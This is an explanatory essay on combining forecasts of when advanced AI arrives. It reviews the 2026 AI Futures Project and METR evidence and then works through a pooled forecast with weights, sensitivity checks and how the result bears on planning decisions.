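Kokotajlo's fourth line of evidence was a comparison of actual AI progress with *AI 2027*, a scenario he and others published in 2025 that predicted the course of AI progress in detail. By August 2026, the real world seemed to be moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. But this comparison also depends on the group's estimates of AI speed-up, and on a scenario that some of the same people wrote.

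Comparing these methods would not easily reveal an error in how they relate AI companies' progress to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter real research tasks than METR's trend implies, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, the task-length method is too optimistic, and so is part of the comparison with *AI 2027*.

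The agreement is still some evidence against a bad mistake in any one threshold, because such a mistake would probably have put that method's date far from the others. How much narrower the forecast should become depends on how correlated the methods' errors are. Averaging three equally uncertain methods would reduce the standard deviation by 42% if their errors were independent, but by only 7% if every pair had a correlation of 0.8. So "slightly more confident" is about right, but the word "independently" is inaccurate.

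### Adjustments after the weighting

The authors then adjusted the combined forecast by hand. Halstead thought the model's probabilities for an Automated Coder, 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, were too high, so he lowered them to 60% and 80%. He cited unknown problems and the possibility that unreliable AI judgment would hold back coding even as technical skill improved. For these two dates, the cut is almost equivalent to giving 11% to 14% of the weight to another model in which the milestone doesn't arrive before 2035, which in effect restores something like Cotra's "none of these".

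Kokotajlo moved his median one month earlier to account for the comparison with *AI 2027*. Lifland again moved his later, for much the same reasons as with the 2025 model. He also cited his record on an earlier model, for which he had moved the median for a similar milestone from December 2028 to 2030. By August, he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

None of these forecasts includes deliberate delay. In August the group decided to forecast development at the fastest technically feasible pace, so anyone who expects governments or companies to slow AI down has to add the delay separately.

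The August forecast lasted less than three months. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Even Kokotajlo, whose timelines had been the shortest, had previously given only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

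The new evidence was about how much AI speeds up research. All three methods rely on a simulation that includes this speedup, so their agreement in August could not have protected the forecast from an error in that estimate. Lifland's argument from his track record also reversed, because he now expected a more demanding milestone before December 2028, a date he had once thought too early for a less demanding one.

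Outsiders can't easily check the evidence for this revision. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data from their report. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter, but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The blogger also thinks many people are only now reacting to things the companies had already said.

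## A full combination with 2026 inputs and its checks

A forecaster in late 2026 has the November revisions and several older estimates that disagree with them. The example below combines four inputs: a reference class of past technologies, a compute estimate, a trend model and an expert panel. It counts years from the end of 2026, and "by 2030" means by the end of 2030. Some of the numbers have no good source. These are labeled "illustrative", and readers should substitute their own.

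### The inputs and their milestones

The reference-class estimate uses Davidson's rule for counting years of failure, and the compute estimate uses Cotra's anchors with 2026 growth rates. The trend model is the November update by Lifland and colleagues, who give a 35–65% chance of a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI) before 2028. The panel comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a June 2026 report on a survey taken that April and May.

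| Input | Milestone | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference class | AI can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost | None |
| Compute | A developer can afford the computation to train a transformative model | No deliberate slowdown |
| Trend model | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Expert panel | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | None |

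The panel's definition of AGI is demanding. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. (A footnote on the same page gives a different standard, top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.) The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, but put AGI twenty years later.

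That 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considered 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives 20%, 40% and 60%, so the panel's unconditional median is about 2057. This is approximate, because the median expert may not be the same person on both questions.

### Adjusting to one milestone

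The example uses the panel's definition of AGI as its target because it is the most precise of the four milestone definitions, but drops the requirement that panelists agree.

The AI Futures Project's August forecast was mainly about an Automated Coder. That is too far from this target to use, because converting it would require an estimate of how long AI takes to get from coding to law, medicine and everything else. The group's direct forecast of TED-AI is much closer. TED-AI requires more ability than the panel's AGI, but it doesn't have to be on sale. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were all unreleased. The example therefore adds an illustrative one year for release.

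The trend and compute estimates also have to allow for a deliberate slowdown. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed. For illustration, the example assumes a one-in-three chance of a slowdown that makes the dates in both estimates five years later. The panel's estimate needs no such adjustment because its question did not include an assumption of uninterrupted progress.

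Metaculus asks about a milestone that can't be adjusted in the same way. In late October 2026, its forecasters gave a median of November 2030 for the first "general AI system", with a 50% chance that it arrives between March 2028 and October 2036. According to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another site, one requirement is to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the definition also includes robotics, which makes the milestone harder to reach than AI that can do remote work. However, the definition doesn't require the ability to pursue long projects, which makes the milestone easier. Because it's unclear which difference matters more, a forecaster can't tell whether to move the date earlier or later, so the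 Metaculus forecast serves only as a comparison.

### Conditioning on the present

For the reference class, the example uses calendar years and a first-trial probability of 1/100, the top of Davidson's preferred range (an illustrative choice). After 70 years of failure, this gives a 5.6% chance over the next ten years, near the average for his three ways of counting trials. With a 10% chance that AGI never arrives, also illustrative, the chance of arrival within t years is:

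0.9 × t / (169 + t)

The compute estimate needs more assumptions:

- Cotra's weights and medians stay the same, with the genome anchor at 10^33 operations. Each anchor has a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, except evolution, which has five (the genome figure and the standard deviations are illustrative).
- Software improves either threefold or tenfold a year, and the two rates start with equal probability (illustrative). Hardware grows fivefold a year.
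- After five years, effective compute only doubles each year (illustrative).
- Arrival takes two years from the time developers can afford the computation (illustrative).

Grok 4, the largest known training run, did not produce the AI being forecast, so we can rule out requirements below its effective compute. This removes 25% of the anchors' probability if software improved tenfold a year, and 11% if it improved threefold. Because the tenfold rate loses more, its own probability falls from 50% to 45%. Before any allowance for a slowdown, the compute estimate gives a 24% chance of arrival by 2030 and 62% by 2035.

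Conditioning hardly changes the panel's answers, which gave almost no probability to 2026. It matters much more for a second Metaculus question, about a "weakly general" system. That forecast's lower quartile, 23 September 2026, has already passed. If the system hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, about 30% of the probability must be removed, and the median moves from September 2027 to late 2028. But some forecasters may think an existing system already qualifies and nobody has tested it properly. They would be right to keep that probability, so a forecaster needs to know what the group believed before removing it.

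### Widening the narrow inputs

The midpoint of the trend model's range is a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028, or a median wait of one year. The example gives the trend model the same spread as the August speed-up method, an illustrative standard deviation of 1.1 on the natural log scale. Without adjustment, the model would then give a 90% chance by 2030 and 98% by 2035.

This is almost certainly too confident. In August, even the most aggressive of the group's model-based distributions gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues now infer a speed-up of that size. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo's August probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 was 23%, so the group's November range is roughly 1.5 to 3 times as high after less than three months.

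The group also reran its model, keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new speed-up. This gave a median of February 2027 for the earlier milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher. But few of the August simulations had reached a speed-up that large, so the result depends on a few atypical simulations. The predicted dates moved later when the group also required the simulations to match a 1.2-times speed-up in May.

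The August surprise was toward faster progress, so it doesn't by itself justify a longer late tail. But the trend model already puts half of its probability in the next year, so it can't move much earlier. Naam's evidence that AI is falling behind METR's trend on real research tasks suggests later dates. The example therefore doubles the spread on the late side only, and the size of that increase is illustrative.

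The panel's forecast needs widening on its early side. Its median expert expected the longest task AI could do with 80% reliability to reach 3 hours 24 minutes by the end of 2026, but METR reported a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The example therefore increases the panel's early-side spread by half, an illustrative amount, which moves its 25th percentile, given arrival this century, from 2039 to 2036.

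### Grouping the inputs that share evidence

Several prominent people shortened their timelines in November, mostly in reaction to one report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It was the biggest influence on Lifland and colleagues, and thezvi describes new predictions by Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, as another reaction to it. Mother Jones also quotes an alarmed Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. Treating their forecasts as separate inputs would count the report three times.

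By the report's main published measurement, Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Other forecasters can't correct a misreading of data they have never seen, so their agreement adds little evidence.

The November update's methods share evidence too. Most of its simple extrapolations put a Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, but they use METR's estimates, Anthropic's automation figures or its employees' reports of their own productivity. In METR's polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier. An employee's guess about working without AI is weak evidence, and several extrapolations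 from such guesses are not much stronger. All the extrapolations therefore enter the pool as one input.

The trend and compute estimates both depend on how fast software improves, so the example treats them as one group.

### Setting weights and pooling

The illustrative weights are 20% for the reference class, 25% for compute, 35% for the trend model and 20% for the panel. A forecaster should write the weights down, with reasons, before calculating anything from them.

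The reference class's weight is the probability that no model of current progress is a good guide. This is less than the one-third weight that suited Estimate A, because widening the other inputs already accounts for part of that doubt. The compute and trend models together get 60%, with the larger share going to the trend model because it uses measurements of how AI already speeds up research. The panel gets only 20% because its members have probably seen most of the other evidence. Epoch AI kept judgments separate from models for a similar reason, and a forecaster could reasonably give the panel no weight.

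The rule is a linear pool, since the models make rival assumptions about how advanced AI will arrive.

| | Weight | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference class | 20% | 2% | 5% | 11% | 27% | about 2240 |
| Compute | 25% | 16% | 49% | 79% | 88% | 2036 |
| Trend model | 35% | 46% | 78% | 92% | 97% | 2032 |
| Expert panel | 20% | 8% | 19% | 40% | 80% | 2057 |
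| **Combined** | | **22%** | **44%** | **62%** | **78%** | **2038** |
| Metaculus (not pooled) | | 51% | 72% | | | 2030 |

The trend model's median has moved from the end of 2027 to 2032. Release adds one year, and the possible slowdown adds about three and a half. If a third of futures are delayed past 2032, half of the total probability has to come from the other two thirds, which moves the median far into the widened tail.

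Metaculus' chance of arrival by 2030 is more than twice the combined estimate. Part of the gap may come from its different milestone, and 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI. The Metaculus forecast has narrowed since February 2025, when a copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 and quartiles of October 2026 and April 2038. By October 2026, the median was seven months later and the lower quartile 17 months later, but the upper quartile was 18 months earlier. The lower quartile moved later because time passed without arrival, and the upper quartile probably moved earlier because of progress in AI.

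### Testing the result

The table shows the results of repeating the calculation after dropping each input in turn, changing the rule, doubling the reference class's width on a log scale, or halving its weight. In each case, the remaining weights keep their proportions.

| Change | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22% | 44% | 62% | 78% | 2038 |
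| Drop the reference class | 27% | 54% | 75% | 90% | 2034 |
| Drop compute | 24% | 43% | 56% | 74% | 2041 |
| Drop the trend model | 9% | 26% | 46% | 67% | 2055 |
| Drop the panel | 26% | 51% | 68% | 77% | 2035 |
| Use the geometric mean of odds | 15% | 39% | 66% | 86% | 2039 |
| Double the reference class's width | 24% | 47% | 65% | 79% | 2037 |
| Halve the reference class's weight | 25% | 49% | 68% | 84% | 2036 |

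The trend model is the only input whose removal changes the whole forecast. Dropping it cuts the chance of arrival by 2030 by more than half and moves the median 17 years later. Dropping compute changes the figures for 2030 and 2035 by no more than two percentage points but moves the median by three years. The combined probability rises slowly around 2040, so a small change in probability there means a large change in date.

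Changing the rule hardly affects the median, but it makes arrival by 2030 seven percentage points less likely and arrival by 2100 eight or nine points more likely. The 2030 figure falls because the reference class puts it at 2%, and the 2100 figure rises because the trend model puts it at 97%.

Doubling the width of the reference-class distribution makes arrival more likely by every date in the table. Its median arrival date is 2195, so stretching it in both directions moves more probability into this century than out of it. Stretching only the late side would leave every figure in the table unchanged.

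Halving the reference class's weight moves the median two years earlier and raises the chance of arrival by 2100 from 78% to 84%, but changes the figure for 2030 by only three points. The weight given to a wide outside view therefore matters mostly for the years after 2035.

### Signs that something has gone wrong

A combined interval narrower than every input is suspicious unless the evidence is independent. Suppose a forecaster used precision weighting to combine four forecasts, each with a standard deviation of 1.1, from people who had all reacted to METR's report. The combined standard deviation would be 0.55, even though all four forecasts drew on the same report. The pool above doesn't have this problem, since its 10th percentile is in late 2028 and its 90th is beyond 2100.

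The combined forecast depends heavily on single assumptions at both ends. The trend model contributes 16 of the 22 percentage points for 2030. Replacing its 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028 with 35% or 65%, the ends of the published range, changes the combined figure only to 21% or 24%. Removing the possible slowdown raises it to 32%, so the invented probability of a political slowdown affects the result more than the disagreement among the trend model's makers.

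The reference class supplies about two thirds of the probability after 2100. Lowering its first-trial probability from 1/100 to 1/1000 reduces the chance of arrival by 2100 from 78% to 73%, while dropping the reference class raises that chance to 90%. The probability after 2100 therefore depends mainly on the 20% weight given to the reference class, which is a judgment. A forecaster should report that probability for a range of weights instead of treating 22% as a finding.

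Changing the weights after seeing the median is also a bad sign. Giving the trend model 25% instead of 35% produces a median of 2041, and giving it 46% produces 2035. All three weights are easy to defend, so a forecaster who already believed in one of these dates could justify the weight that produces it. If the result looks wrong, it is better to find the input responsible and ask what evidence would change its distribution. Any correction should stay whichever way the median moves.

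### Which part of the forecast a decision needs

The median of 2038 is a poor guide to most decisions, because the chance of arrival from 2036 through 2039 is only about 8%. Much of the probability lies either earlier or much later.

Emergency plans and safeguards depend on the early end of the forecast. The combined forecast gives about a 13% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, shortly before the current US presidential term ends. That is enough to justify preparing now, because a government that waits until the timing is clearer may have only crude measures left. It can prepare without believing that early arrival is the most likely outcome, just as a town near a volcano plans an evacuation without expecting an eruption this year.

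Anyone deciding whether to slow AI down should use the 32% forecast for 2030 rather than the 22%. The 22% already includes a one-in-three chance that somebody slows it down, so a government that was reassured by that figure and did nothing would be counting its own possible action as a reason not to act.

The middle of the distribution matters most for a career change, a book or a new research organisation. If such a project takes five years to produce results and would lose all its value if advanced AI arrived first, a 26% chance of arrival by then leaves it with 74% of its expected value. It is still a better choice than a quick alternative if it would otherwise be at least 1.35 times as valuable. For a ten-year project, the factor is 1.9.

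The five-year calculation holds up well under the first check, which drops each input in turn. The chance that the project is too late stays between 13% and 32%, so the project keeps 68% to 87% of its value. Five-year projects can therefore be worthwhile whichever input is right. The case for urgent work may still be stronger than these numbers imply, because fewer people work on the problems now than will later, and it is easier to see what would help if AI arrives soon.

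Planning for pensions, universities and other long-lived institutions depends on the probability that the milestone arrives late. The combined forecast gives a 38% chance that it hasn't arrived by 2050, which rises to 54% without the trend model and falls to 25% without the reference class. Over a wait that long, the leading companies, the main chip suppliers and the governments in charge could all change. A plan for those decades should rely as little as possible on who holds power in 2026, even if that makes it less effective for an arrival in 2028.
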